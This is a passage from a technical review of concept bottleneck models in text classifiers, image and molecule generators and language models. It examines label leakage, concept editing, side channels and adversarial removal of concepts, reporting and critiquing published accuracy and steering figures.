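The full model is within about half a percentage point of ordinary RoBERTa on every dataset, and slightly ahead on two. Without the third step, the model trails RoBERTa by up to five points and beats the stand-in only on AG News.

### The class label inside the concept labels

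The third step uses the text's true class, which is the very thing the classifier is supposed to predict from the concepts. Consider an invented Yelp review that praises the lobster and complains about the bill. Suppose the embedding model gives these scores:

| Concept | Proposed for | Score | Target if the review is negative | Target if it is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overpriced | negative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
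| Rude staff | negative | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Delicious food | positive | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Great value | positive | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

If a review calls the food delicious but overpriced, the target for "delicious food" is zero when the rating is low, and the target for "overpriced" is zero when it is high. Anyone can therefore tell the class without reading the review, by checking which group of concepts has non-zero targets.

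The step does remove many errors. For example, a report on a football match should have a value of zero for "initial public offerings", even if an embedding model assigns it a nonzero value. But even if every zero were correct, the pattern of zeros would still reveal the class.

At test time the class is unknown, so the concept layer has to guess it in order to reproduce targets like these. If training minimised the squared error, the best possible output for each concept would be

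value = positive part of the score × probability, given the text, of the class the concept belongs to

Sun and colleagues use a different measure of similarity, so the formula holds only roughly for their model. But their measure also rewards the layer for predicting the class, so a high value for "overpriced" means something like "this review mentions prices and is probably negative". A high value for any other concept proposed for negative reviews also means that the review is probably negative.

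In the image classifiers, leakage mostly came from training a concept predictor to be useful for the final task. Here it is already in the labels, so the usual remedies don't work. Independent training would teach the linear layer on targets that reveal the class, and rounding the values to yes or no would leave the pattern of zeros intact. An experimenter also could not simulate an expert by copying these targets into the concept layer, because that would tell the classifier the class. The cleaned bird labels of Koh and colleagues had a similar flaw, but they at least described traits that most birds of the species had.

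The gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concepts became more accurate. The third step adds no information about concepts beyond what the class implies, and training the whole model to reproduce class-dependent targets is close to ordinary fine-tuning on the class.

Some of Sun and colleagues' explanations also seem to reflect the predicted class more than the text. One SST2 sentence calls a film "a very witty take on change, risk and romance". The model has a unit for clever humour, but it is not among the five concepts that contributed most to the prediction. Those include a diverse ensemble cast, touching moments and stylish costumes, none of which the sentence mentions. The same three concepts are in the top five for another positive sentence, about a colourful film in the style of the director Pedro Almodóvar. For a Yelp review by a customer angry that a $25 haircut now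 cost $32, the explanation sensibly lists excessive fees, but also excessive ads and the lack of a valet service.

Sun and colleagues asked paid online workers to judge the concepts in two tasks. In the first, workers saw a concept with the five texts that most activated its unit, and rated how well the texts matched it from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.12, against 2.75 for a comparison model. In the second, workers compared explanations of the same prediction. About half of their answers favoured the new model, and fewer than a third favoured the other.

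The first task covered only the five most strongly activated concepts for each dataset, and on SST2 the two models tied at 3.47. The baseline is also unclear, because the main text names the stand-in for the older systems, but the appendix describes randomly chosen texts and explanations, which would be much easier to beat. Either way, high ratings for the texts that activate a concept most don't rule out leakage. The top texts for "overpriced" can all be about high prices even if the unit also responds weakly to every other bad review.

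### Removing a concept from the classifier

In their main editing experiment, Sun and colleagues remove a concept entirely by switching off its unit or deleting its weights in the linear layer. They call this concept unlearning and propose it for concepts that a user considers unfair or subjective, such as "overpriced", since what counts as expensive depends on the customer and the place.

Removing the concept "overpriced" changed the classifier's predictions for 2,726 Yelp test reviews from negative to positive. A separate model, trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another, found that 2,162 of these reviews (79%) strongly implied that something was overpriced. Removing "unappetizing food" changed 370 predictions, and 313 of those reviews (85%) passed the same test for that concept.

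These counts show that the unit for "overpriced" matters to the classifier and that its effect falls largely on reviews about high prices. Many studies of edited concepts lack such measurements. But the counts don't include the share of reviews that stayed negative and also complain of high prices. If many do, the 79% is weaker evidence that the unit mainly affects reviews about price. Sun and colleagues also didn't test whether removing other negative concepts would have changed the classification of the same reviews.

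Leaked class information could also explain some of the 564 changed reviews that did not pass the test, although the judging model must have made mistakes too. If "overpriced" partly encodes "probably negative", removing it lowers the "negative" score of every bad review, and the reviews nearest the boundary change first. The other negative concepts still encode the same guess about the class, so the edit does not remove whatever the price contributed to that guess. The last layer is linear, so the edit's effect on a class score can be calculated exactly, but the user cannot tell how much of that effect is due to the price.

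The leak is partial. In the printed example of a changed review, which praises lobster tails but complains about the cost, the units for flavour and portion size were active even though the classifier had classified the review as negative. Evidently, the trained layer does not reproduce its targets exactly, and mixed reviews keep some of their positive concepts.

Removing a concept this way steers the classifier rather than correcting it, since it doesn't restore a true value. Before the removal, the classifier was right on 98% of Yelp test reviews, so most of the changed predictions had presumably matched the reviewer's rating. A user who wants prices ignored may accept that. Sun and colleagues report neither the accuracy after removal nor any test in which an expert corrects wrong concept values.

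*Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification* (Zheng, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes a later classifier for tasks with very few examples. It predicts only from the similarity between text and concepts, which resembles the first two steps of Sun and colleagues' method without the third. No layer learns to reproduce labels that contain the answer, so the class cannot enter the concept values that way.

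### Fewer concepts, and a small gain from correcting them

An expert cannot check hundreds of concepts for every text, so Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, look for the shortest list that is sufficient for the task. A small language model identifies the topics of each text, and a clustering method merges similar topics into candidate concepts. Each candidate's score is how much it matters to an already trained classifier multiplied by how reliably a linear rule can detect it in that classifier's internal states.

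The method starts with enough concepts to cover at least 99% of the training texts and adds more in rounds. In each round, it trains one version that uses only the named concepts and another that also has a side channel. When the concepts-only version reaches at least 95% of the other's performance, Bhan and colleagues call the list complete and discard the side channel.

On AG News, a BERT classifier built this way used 12 concepts and was 90.6% accurate, against 91.0% for ordinary BERT. Bhan and colleagues also measured how well each system detects its concepts, using the F1 score, which is high only if a system finds most of the texts with a concept and raises few false alarms. Their classifier scored 74.5 out of 100, while C3M scored 68.8 and the model of Sun and colleagues scored 56.0, both with 41 concepts. Across five datasets and two pretrained models, scores ranged from 62.3 to 99.3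 for Bhan and colleagues' method and from 25.2 to 69.2 for that of Sun and colleagues. The lower scores are what one would expect if the values in Sun and colleagues' concept layer follow the class, but they don't prove this. A language model produced the reference labels, and Bhan and colleagues had to convert the layer's continuous values to yes or no before scoring them.

They also tested corrections and printed the resulting accuracies, which the earlier text studies had not done:

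| Accuracy (%) after correcting | No concepts | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 90.6 | 91.3 | 91.6 | 91.7 | 91.8 |
| Film genres | 92.7 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

The first correction accounts for more than half of the gain. Four corrections removed about 13% of the errors on AG News and 18% on film genres, while correcting two of ten concepts on the knee x-rays lowered the error by about a quarter. The text classifiers had less room for improvement, and their "expert" relied on labels from a language model, which may explain the smaller reduction. The missing information may also lie outside the list of concepts.

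The test for completeness cannot rule that out, because it compares accuracies on predicted concept values, which can contain leaked information. The single-concept x-ray models of Margeloiu and colleagues were nearly as accurate as a full bottleneck, so they might well have passed a similar test. The completeness score of Havasi and colleagues is stricter, since it measures how much the concepts themselves reveal about the answer. The side channel is meant to draw leaked information away from the concepts during training, but that information is lost when the channel is removed. A list of concepts can also pass the test when the classifier is much less accurate than the original. On medical abstracts, the BERT version with its final 15 concepts was 56.7% accurate, compared with 62.7% for ordinary BERT.

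*AnyBottle* (2026) shortens the list in a similar way. It adds concepts one at a time, choosing each to explain cases where the bottleneck disagrees with an ordinary classifier. It also trains the bottleneck to predict from any number of concepts at the top of the list, so that it can classify an easy text with only a few.

### Essays, hate speech and layers inside the network

Grading is a natural use for editable concepts because teachers already work from lists of criteria. *EssayCBM* (Chaudhary, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) predicts eight scores for an essay, including thesis clarity, use of evidence and grammar, and computes the grade from those scores alone. Its accuracy was 81.1% with BERT and 79.4% with RoBERTa, compared with 80.7% for direct grading with either model. A teacher who disagrees with a score can change it in a web page and see the new grade immediately.

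Chaudhary and colleagues demonstrate editing but do not measure whether teachers' changes improve the grades. The training labels for the eight scores came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the authors leave testing the system's agreement with instructors to future work. If a teacher's 4 for clarity is equivalent to Gemini's 3, the final layer will treat a sound correction as a higher score than the teacher meant. *REC-CBM* (2026), which presents a later grading system, criticises earlier bottlenecks for ignoring such measurement errors and the order of the scores.

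*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) uses simple adjectives as concepts for hate speech and the replies that oppose it, and has language models judge how well each adjective fits a text. Earlier systems mostly used short free-text descriptions with no common format. A single adjective is easier to judge consistently, which should also help users understand what changing its value means.

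Most of these classifiers have one concept layer, close to the output. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) instead places concept bottlenecks at several layers of a pretrained language model. It cites work by Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), who also insert concept layers into such models and sometimes choose the concepts from outside knowledge. Concepts inside the network can show more of how a prediction develops, but an edit there passes through the later layers, which makes its effect harder to predict.

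## Editing image generators through a concept layer

When a user edits a concept in an image generator, the requested attribute should appear and the rest of the picture should stay the same. Researchers have measured whether the attribute appears far more often than whether the rest is preserved. For most of the success rates below, an edit that adds a smile would therefore count as a success even if it also produced a different person.

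### Concept vectors inside a generator

Ismail and colleagues built concept layers into three kinds of generator. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to turn random noise into images and a second to tell those images from real ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short vector and learns to rebuild the image from it. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps.

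In all three, the concept layer splits the network in two. The first part turns its input into an internal vector h. The layer then turns h into one vector per concept, as in the concept embedding model of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues. Each is a mixture of a "present" and an "absent" vector, weighted by the predicted probability p that the concept is present. The layer also computes one vector for everything the concepts leave out. The second part produces the image from all these vectors, placed side by side. To add a smile, a user sets p for "smiling" to 1.

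Training minimises

task loss + α × concept loss + β × orthogonality loss

The task loss is whatever that kind of generator normally minimises. The concept loss compares each p with the human label of the training image. The orthogonality loss is meant to keep the unnamed vector from duplicating the concepts. For each image it is

(1/k) × sum over the k concepts of |cos(concept vector, unnamed vector)|

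which is 0 when the unnamed vector is at right angles to every concept vector and 1 when it is parallel to all of them.

However, vectors at right angles can still carry the same information. Suppose the vector for "smiling" is (1, 0) for a smiling face and (−1, 0) for a serious one, while the unnamed vector is (0, 1) for a smiling face and (0, −1) for a serious one. The cosine is zero in both cases, so the loss is also zero, but the second part of the network can detect the smile from either vector. If a user changes only the named vector from serious to smiling, the unnamed vector still encodes a serious face.

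The position of the concept layer depends on the type of generator. In a VAE it is the first layer of the decoder, the part that rebuilds the image. In a GAN it supplies the generator's input. Random noise has no concept labels, so Ismail and colleagues add an encoder that turns labelled photographs into input vectors for training. Most diffusion models use a network that shrinks the image in stages and then expands it, and the concept layer sits just after the narrowest point. These networks normally have direct links from the shrinking half to the expanding half. Unless the designer removes them, those links form a second side channel, and no orthogonality loss applies to it.

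### How often the edits worked in 2024

Ismail and colleagues compared their layer with conditional generators, which take the desired labels as an extra input. For GANs, they used the conditional GAN and the auxiliary-classifier GAN, whose second network also learns to classify images. For diffusion models, they used guidance, which pushes each denoising step toward the label, both with and without a classifier. Each figure is the percentage of images originally lacking a concept in which an outside classifier found that concept after the edit.

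| Method | Birds, 10 concepts | Faces, 8 concepts | Faces, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional GAN | 5.4 | 8.7 | 2.9 |
| Auxiliary-classifier GAN | 18.5 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| GAN with concept layer | 21.3 | 25.6 | 23.1 |
| Diffusion, classifier-free guidance | 2.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Diffusion, classifier guidance | 2.1 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| Diffusion with concept layer | 14.8 | 13.8 | 12.6 |
| Conditional VAE | 1.2 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
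| VAE with concept layer | 10.7 | 16.3 | 15.5 |

The concept layer did best within each family, and its success rate hardly fell when the number of face concepts rose from 8 to 40. But even the best generator failed in about three edits out of four. Success also varied widely between concepts. The GAN with a concept layer succeeded in 53.7% of requests for a male face but only 8.2% of requests for an open mouth, compared with 13.5% for the older auxiliary-classifier GAN. The older method also did better when the experimenters changed four or five attributes together. With five, it scored 55.0%, compared with 36.0% for the GAN with a concept layer.

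The baselines look surprisingly weak, so a margin of "ten times better" over them is not very informative. When Ismail and colleagues removed the concept loss from their GAN, nothing tied a vector to its name, but 11.0% of edits on the faces still succeeded, presumably because almost any disturbance makes some attributes appear by chance. Both conditional GANs scored below this chance level, so they can hardly have been responding to their labels.

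The same experiments support the other parts of the design. Without the orthogonality loss, the success rate fell from 25.6% to 19.9%. Without the unnamed vector, it fell to 16.5% and the images became much worse. A GAN with human labels for only about a fifth of its training images was as steerable as one with labels for all of them.

Ismail and colleagues also checked 50 edited faces from the VAE by eye, and judged that 87% reflected the requested changes to "male" and "smiling". In the automatic test, the success rates for these two attributes were 14.3% and 19.4%. The 50 faces were a random sample, so some probably had the attribute already, while the automatic test used only images that lacked it. That may explain part of the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

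Adding the layer barely changed image quality. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones and is lower for better images. FID went from 9.0 to 9.1 for StyleGAN2, a high-quality GAN, from 9.1 to 9.3 for the diffusion model, and from 8.4 to 8.2 for the VAE. These figures come from unedited random samples, so they show that the layer does little harm without editing. The evidence for larger settings, faces at 1024 by 1024 pixels and a diffusion model with 155 concepts such as artistic styles, consists of example images.

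### Fitting a bottleneck to a finished generator

The 2024 method requires training a generator from scratch on labelled images. In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues freeze a trained generator and insert a small network, the concept-bottleneck autoencoder, between two of its layers. An encoder E takes the generator's internal state w and outputs raw scores for the concepts and 40 unnamed numbers. A decoder D rebuilds the state from these, and the generator's remaining layers produce the image.

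Training needs no photographs, because the generator supplies its own images and a separate classifier labels them. These machine-made labels are called pseudo-labels. Each training step has three aims:

1. The rebuilt state should match w, and the image drawn from it should match the original image.
2. The concept scores should match the pseudo-labels.
3. An edit should work. The procedure picks a concept at random, edits it and draws the new image. The pseudo-labels of the new image should equal the old ones except for the chosen concept. E should reach the same verdict when it reads the edited state.

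Every yes-or-no concept has two scores, for instance −1.5 for "smiling" and 2.0 for "not smiling", and an edit swaps them. The user therefore doesn't have to choose a new value, and D receives numbers in the range it was trained on.

The unnamed numbers stay fixed during the swap, so if they also encoded the old expression, the new face would tend to come out wrong and training would penalise it. This discourages the overlap more directly than an orthogonality loss, which acts on the angle between two vectors and is not used here. In a test on StyleGAN2 with the weakest pseudo-labels, the two losses in the third step raised the success rate from 6.5% to 20.6%, though FID worsened from 9.9 to 12.8. As with RandInt in classifiers, including edits in training makes a model respond better to them.

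### Searching for an edit

Kulkarni and colleagues also tried a different way of editing. Instead of changing the concept scores and decoding them, they search for a small change δ to the state w that leads E to report the desired concepts c*:

minimise concept loss(E(w + δ), c*), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

The search takes 50 steps. Each step computes which way to move each number in the state to reduce the loss, then moves it slightly in that direction, keeping it within ε (here 0.1) of its starting value. The frozen generator then generates the image from w + δ.

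Because D plays no part in this, Kulkarni and colleagues dropped it and trained only a concept predictor, which they call the concept controller, using the second of the three aims above. The controller takes less computation to train, but they acknowledge that it is no longer a bottleneck, since the generator never receives its output. The method closely resembles the one Laguna and colleagues devised for ordinary classifiers.

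The table gives success rates in percent, measured on 5,000 images per concept. CelebA-HQ is a higher-resolution set of face images. The 2024 column contains the figures that Ismail and colleagues published, because Kulkarni and colleagues could not reproduce them with the released code.

| Images and generator | 2024 method | Autoencoder, swap | Autoencoder, search | Controller, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
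| CelebA, GAN | 25.6 | 47.3 | 61.1 | 51.1 |
| CelebA, diffusion | 13.8 | 23.7 | 38.1 | 41.5 |
| CelebA-HQ, StyleGAN2 | – | 40.3 | 61.7 | 68.0 |
| CelebA-HQ, diffusion | – | 23.5 | 50.5 | 56.7 |
| Birds, GAN | 21.3 | 20.9 | 46.0 | 48.9 |
| Birds, diffusion | 14.8 | 25.6 | 36.9 | 44.5 |
| Birds, StyleGAN2 | – | 10.5 | 65.1 | 44.7 |

Search beat the swap in every row. On the birds, the swap did no better than the 2024 method with a GAN, and with StyleGAN2 it succeeded about one time in ten. So the larger gains come from search, which uses the concept predictor as a guide but bypasses the concept layer. That difference should matter to anyone who wants the generator to compute its output from named concepts, though it may not matter to someone who only wants steerable images.

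The search uses an algorithm from adversarial attacks, which look for tiny changes to an image that fool a classifier. It could fool the predictor in the same way, so that the predictor detects a smile while the generated face stays serious. Bing and Shao's language models failed in much this way when a search optimised their concept codes. Kulkarni and colleagues guard against this by judging the finished images with a separate classifier, so an edit that only fools the predictor counts as a failure.

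That judge was trained on the same kind of labels as the classifier that supplied the pseudo-labels, so the two might make the same mistakes. A user study suggests that this is not a serious problem. Online workers saw a smile in 79% of the faces edited by search through the autoencoder, and the judge detected one in 77%. For edits toward "female", the figures were 42% and 43%. The largest disagreement was over swaps toward "smiling", where workers saw a smile in 77% of the faces and the judge detected one in only 66%. The judge's figure was clearly higher than the workers' only for the controller's edits toward "female", at 27% against 20%.

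The method depends heavily on the quality of its pseudo-labels. The results in the table rely on classifiers trained on labelled photographs. When the labels came instead from CLIP, a model that matches images with text and needs no concept labels, the success rate of the search on StyleGAN2 faces fell by about half, from 61.7% to 29.2%. With a version of CLIP adapted on 128 labelled images, it was 38.7%.

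### Three different average gains

Kulkarni and colleagues report average gains of 23, 31 and 28 percentage points over the 2024 method. The three figures come from different comparisons.

The 23% is for the GAN on CelebA with eight concepts, where the autoencoder with swaps gained 21.7 points and the controller gained 25.5, an average of 23.6. The 31% is for GANs edited by search through the autoencoder, in a separate test on 1,000 images per concept. The gains were 23.8 points on birds, 34.3 on faces with 8 concepts and 35.2 on faces with 40. The 28% is for diffusion models and matches none of the averages in the paper. It probably comes from either the controller's average gain over the same three settings, which was 29.1 points, or its gain on faces with eight concepts, which was 28.0.

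The autoencoder and controller take less time to train than the 2024 method. For StyleGAN2, Kulkarni and colleagues put the training time on one V100 graphics processor at 50 hours for the 2024 method, 14 for the autoencoder and 6 for the controller. For a diffusion model at 256 by 256 pixels, the figures are 240, 29.5 and 8.3 hours. The autoencoder and controller figures leave out the training of the original generator, which is reasonable if somebody has already trained it.

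The effect on image quality depends on whether the picture passes through the autoencoder. StyleGAN2 alone had an FID of 7.66 on CelebA-HQ, which rose to 9.52 with the autoencoder inserted and 9.65 after swaps. After edits by search, it was 7.67 with the autoencoder's predictor and 7.65 with the controller. Kulkarni and colleagues compare these figures with the 2024 method's 9.1, but that figure comes from the 64-by-64-pixel version of CelebA, so it is better to compare each method's increase over its own starting point. By that measure, the autoencoder reduces quality more than the layer of Ismail and colleagues does.

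### What else changes in the picture

None of these measures would show that an edit meant to add a smile also turned brown hair blond. The success rate covers only the requested concept. FID compares whole collections of images, so it can stay low even if every edit replaces one realistic person with another.

Such side effects are likely wherever attributes occur together in the training data. *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025) gives an example from a face editor without a concept layer. When the editor added bangs to a man's face, it also added traces of makeup and altered his identity. On women's faces, it tended to strengthen the makeup. The paper attributes this to edits that change many entries of the generator's internal state at once, and proposes restricting how many change.

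The losses of Ismail and colleagues don't prevent this, because they separate the named concepts from the unnamed vector but not from each other. The "present" vector for one concept can therefore affect another. The third training aim of Kulkarni and colleagues is stricter, because it penalises changes to any other named concept in an edited image. Their search also specifies every concept, and the limit ε keeps the edited state close to the old one. They observe in example images that edits by search changed other concepts less than swaps did, but they give no rate for this.

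Identity is harder to protect, since no concept in the list stands for it. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) measured how well three text-guided editors of retinal photographs preserved identity. These editors are not concept bottlenecks, but the same question applies to them. The study used classifiers to check whether an edited image still showed the same eye and a patient of the same sex. For two of the three editors, settings chosen only for realism and edit success produced stronger edits than settings chosen with identity also in mind. The weaker edits preserved identity better and were almost as realistic and successful. In the worst case, human readers judged the original and edited images to show different eyes more often than the same eye.

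Several later designs alter the bottleneck itself to reduce unwanted changes. *CoCo-Bot* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) removes the unnamed part. Its network gives each internal state of StyleGAN2 an energy for each of eight concepts, which is low when the state fits the concept. Generation starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the state to lower the weighted sum of these energies. To negate a concept, the user gives it a small negative weight. On CelebA-HQ, the images matched the intended concepts 75.7% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the earlier post-hoc bottleneck, and FID was practically the same.

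Kim and colleagues say that their edits produce no unwanted entanglement, and their evidence is again a set of example images. It is also doubtful that all the information passes through the concepts, because eight attributes cannot determine a face. The remaining detail has to come from the random noise that generation starts from, so that noise is also a side channel, even though the design has no unit for it.

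In *A Probabilistic Hard Concept Bottleneck for Steerable Generative Models*, Martínez-García, Vazquez Alvarez and colleagues (2026) keep the bottleneck but restrict its values to yes or no, as Havasi and colleagues did to counter leakage in classifiers. A user can then also generate an image directly from a list of concepts, without an existing image to edit. Martínez-García and colleagues tested switching concepts both on and off, whereas Ismail and colleagues had tested only switching them on. They report that yes-or-no values consistently improved steering.

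*Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* argues that a layer inserted into the network suits a GAN, which generates an image in one pass, better than a diffusion model, which runs the network many times. Its method therefore moves the concepts into the compressed space where denoising happens, and the paper reports better control on images of faces and birds than earlier methods.

### From faces to molecules

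Side effects can be measured more reliably in molecules than in images, because software can determine exactly whether a molecule contains a given substructure, whereas image classifiers can make errors. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* applies both the trained-in concept layer and the concept controller to a VAE that generates molecular graphs, in which atoms are points and bonds are the links between them. The dataset contained about 134,000 organic molecules, each with at most nine atoms other than hydrogen. The concepts were substructures, such as a four-membered ring. The study did not test control over the more complex properties that drug designers ultimately want, such as low toxicity.

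Without any edits, 73.8% of the ordinary VAE's molecules were chemically valid, compared with 68.5% to 74.1% for VAEs with a concept layer, depending on the set of concepts. The molecules from the VAEs with a concept layer resembled real ones more closely, scoring between 4.49 and 6.14 on a chemical counterpart of FID (lower is better), compared with 6.60 for the ordinary VAE.

For the steering tests, the experimenters measured how often an edit produced the requested substructure, counting invalid molecules as failures, and how many of the other concepts stayed the same. They compared both designs with a conditional VAE, which receives the list of substructures as an extra input. They tried two kinds of edit. The first changes one concept and leaves the rest of the list alone, which can describe a molecule that cannot exist. For example, no molecule fits if a user switches on "four-membered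 ring" while "ring" remains off. The second finds the combination in the training data that contains the requested concept and differs from the current list in the fewest places, so in this example it would also switch on "ring".

The table shows the results, in percent, for adding a substructure with one of the study's two sets of ten concepts and with a set of 35 concepts chosen to have little correlation.

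| Method and edit | 10 concepts: added | 10 concepts: others kept | 35 concepts: added | 35 concepts: others kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional VAE, one concept | 16.1 | 78.2 | 15.1 | 79.0 |
| Concept layer, one concept | 32.0 | 54.8 | 13.5 | 72.7 |
| Controller, one concept | 18.8 | 66.7 | 13.3 | 70.7 |
| Conditional VAE, nearest combination | 18.5 | 74.5 | 18.9 | 73.6 |
| Concept layer, nearest combination | 35.9 | 55.6 | 25.1 | 56.3 |
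| Controller, nearest combination | 9.0 | 85.4 | 5.2 | 87.3 |

With ten concepts, the concept layer added the requested substructure twice as often as the conditional VAE, but it kept only 54.8% of the other concepts. Each of the ten concepts appears in roughly half of all molecules, so an unrelated molecule would match on about half of them. Many of the successful edits may therefore have replaced the molecule instead of modifying it. The success rate alone, which was the measure used for faces, would not have revealed this.

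With 35 concepts, changing one at a time worked slightly worse in both designs than in the conditional VAE. Moving to the nearest real combination instead raised the concept layer's success rate from 13.5% to 25.1%, which suggests that impossible combinations caused many of the failures. Fewer of the other concepts stayed the same, partly because this kind of edit changes some of them on purpose.

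The controller also trades off making the requested change against preserving the rest of the molecule. When asked for the nearest combination, it kept most of the molecule but rarely added the substructure. With ten concepts and single edits, raising its search radius ε from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the success rate from 13.3% to 18.8%, but the share of other concepts preserved fell from 77.7% to 66.7%. The controller's predictor correctly identified only 64% to 77% of the concepts in generated molecules, compared with 88% on CelebA faces, so the search often relied on incorrect predictions.

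The study suggests that leakage may explain the uneven results, and its figures support this. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, and the decoder uses no randomness, so those answers alone could produce at most 1,024 distinct molecules. But the generator with the concept set in the table produced about 5,800 distinct valid molecules from 10,000 random starting points. The decoder must be receiving much more information than ten yes-or-no answers, whether through the decimals of the concept values or through unnamed units. Most of that extra information stays the same when a user changes one value, and it can counteract the edit.

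## Concept layers with a side channel in language and protein models

A language model depends on its side channel even more than the molecule generators do. Sun and colleagues try to keep the named concepts out of this channel in their text-generating model, CB-LLM, by training a separate classifier to detect them there.

### Five losses

Sun and colleagues start from Llama 3, a pretrained language model with eight billion parameters. At each position in a text, the model turns the tokens so far (words or pieces of words) into a long vector. Two new layers each take this vector as input. The concept layer has one unit per concept and sets negative values to zero, while the unsupervised layer consists of unnamed units. A final linear layer uses the outputs of both to score every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

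Training minimises the sum of five terms:

- The concept loss is high when the unit for the text's true label does not stand out from the other concept units.
- The token loss, standard for language models, is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next.
- A sparsity penalty shrinks the weights that lead from concept units to words, as in the classification version.
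- The detection loss trains a small linear classifier to recognise the text's concept from the unsupervised layer alone.
- The negative entropy loss trains the unsupervised layer to defeat that classifier. It is the sum of p × log p over the classifier's probabilities p.

With four news topics, the last term is 0 when the classifier is certain of one topic and falls to its minimum of −1.39 when the classifier gives each topic a probability of 25%. Training with opposing objectives, like the last two terms here, is called adversarial. Sun and colleagues discard the classifier after training.

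The token loss works against this removal. Knowing the topic of a text about sport makes its next word easier to predict, so ordinary training tends to put the topic into the unsupervised layer. The sparsity penalty adds to the problem because it applies to weights from the concept units but not to weights from the unnamed units. Without the adversarial terms, the training loss is therefore lower when the topic passes through the side channel.

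### From a concept value to the next word

Suppose the news version of the model has begun a story about a summit and must choose between two words, "coach" and "minister". In this invented example, the "sport" unit has a value of 2 and a weight of 0.03 to "coach". The "world" unit has a value of 10 and a weight of 0.02 to "minister". The unsupervised layer adds 1.0 to the score of "coach" and 1.5 to that of "minister":

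coach = 0.03 × 2 + 1.0 = 1.06

minister = 0.02 × 10 + 1.5 = 1.70

If these were the only two words, softmax would give "minister" a probability of 65%. To steer the model toward sport, Sun and colleagues set the "sport" unit to 100 and every other concept unit to 0. The scores become 4.0 for "coach" and 1.5 for "minister", which raises the probability of "coach" from 35% to 92%. The model picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the same concept values. Words about sport accumulate in the text, which makes further sport words more likely.

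Suppose that the unsupervised layer also carries the topic, as the unnamed unit in the bird classifier carried wing colour. Training might then leave the "sport" unit with a weight of only 0.005 and the "world" unit with 0.003, while the unsupervised layer adds 1.05 to "coach" and 1.67 to "minister". The scores before the edit are still 1.06 and 1.70, so the token loss is the same. But after the edit, "coach" scores only 1.55, still below "minister" at 1.67.

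### Steering results

Sun and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the four datasets they had used for classification, with the dataset's labels as the concepts. For the steering test, they gave the model no prompt, set one concept unit to 100 and the others to 0, and generated several 100-token texts for each concept. They then used a RoBERTa classifier to check whether each text belonged to the requested class. The figures are percentages, except for the number of concepts and the perplexities.

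| | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Concept detection, CB-LLM | 96.4 | 98.6 | 94.4 | 99.2 |
| Detection, Llama 3 fine-tuned as a classifier | 96.9 | 98.5 | 94.9 | 99.2 |
| Steering success, CB-LLM | 82 | 95 | 85 | 76 |
| Steering success, no adversarial training | 57 | 69 | 52 | 21 |
| Success expected if edits did nothing | 50 | 50 | 25 | 7 |
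| Perplexity, CB-LLM | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity, no adversarial training | 59.2 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 35.1 |
| Perplexity, fine-tuned Llama 3 | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

Detection measures how often the unit for the correct label has the highest value in the concept layer. It is accurate with or without adversarial training, which hardly changes it. But when someone edits the concept units, adversarial training raises steering success by about 25 percentage points with two concepts, 33 with four and 55 with fourteen.

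Sun and colleagues describe the scores without adversarial training as close to random, which is fair for SST2. On AG News and DBpedia, however, the scores are respectively two and three times what an edit with no effect would achieve. The concept units evidently have some influence even when the side channel can carry the same information.

The loss of fluency varies. Perplexity on Yelp is twice that of the ordinary model, and adversarial training roughly doubles perplexity on SST2. Sun and colleagues consider such differences unimportant because text that is not fluent can have a perplexity of around 500. They also built CB-LLM on Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and on Mistral with seven billion. Steering success ranged from 86% to 93% with Llama 2 and from 62% to 85% with Mistral. Across all three base models and four datasets, CB-LLM had a higher perplexity than its ordinary counterpart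 in ten of twelve comparisons.

Bing and Shao, who reproduced the Yelp steering score in 2026, point out that CB-LLM steers only one attribute on each dataset. A user can ask for a positive review or for a story about sport, but no single model has units for both sentiment and topic. The empty prompt also makes the test easier, because there is no earlier text to push the model toward a different topic, as the summit story did in the example.

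The chatbot with four units is closer to practical use, since it has to answer a user's question. Sun and colleagues trained it on two collections of toxic and ordinary conversations. On test data, it distinguished harmful questions from benign ones with 99.96% accuracy, and its replies followed the user's setting, benign or toxic, 91.4% of the time. Whoever controls the units chooses the kind of reply, so the chatbot doesn't refuse harmful questions automatically, and the same control can make it more harmful. The detection accuracy may be partly due to the data, because if one collection supplied most of the harmful questions, a unit could do well by detecting that collection's style.

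### What the adversarial classifier can miss

Adversarial removal is older than concept bottlenecks for text, and its main weakness was known early. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversarial classifier tried to detect the author's race from the network's internal vector. By the end, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, no better than guessing. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same vectors. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. When the network was trained without an adversary, a classifier reached 64.5%, so adversarial training had removed only part of the information about race. Using larger adversaries, or several at once, reduced the remaining information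 but did not eliminate it.

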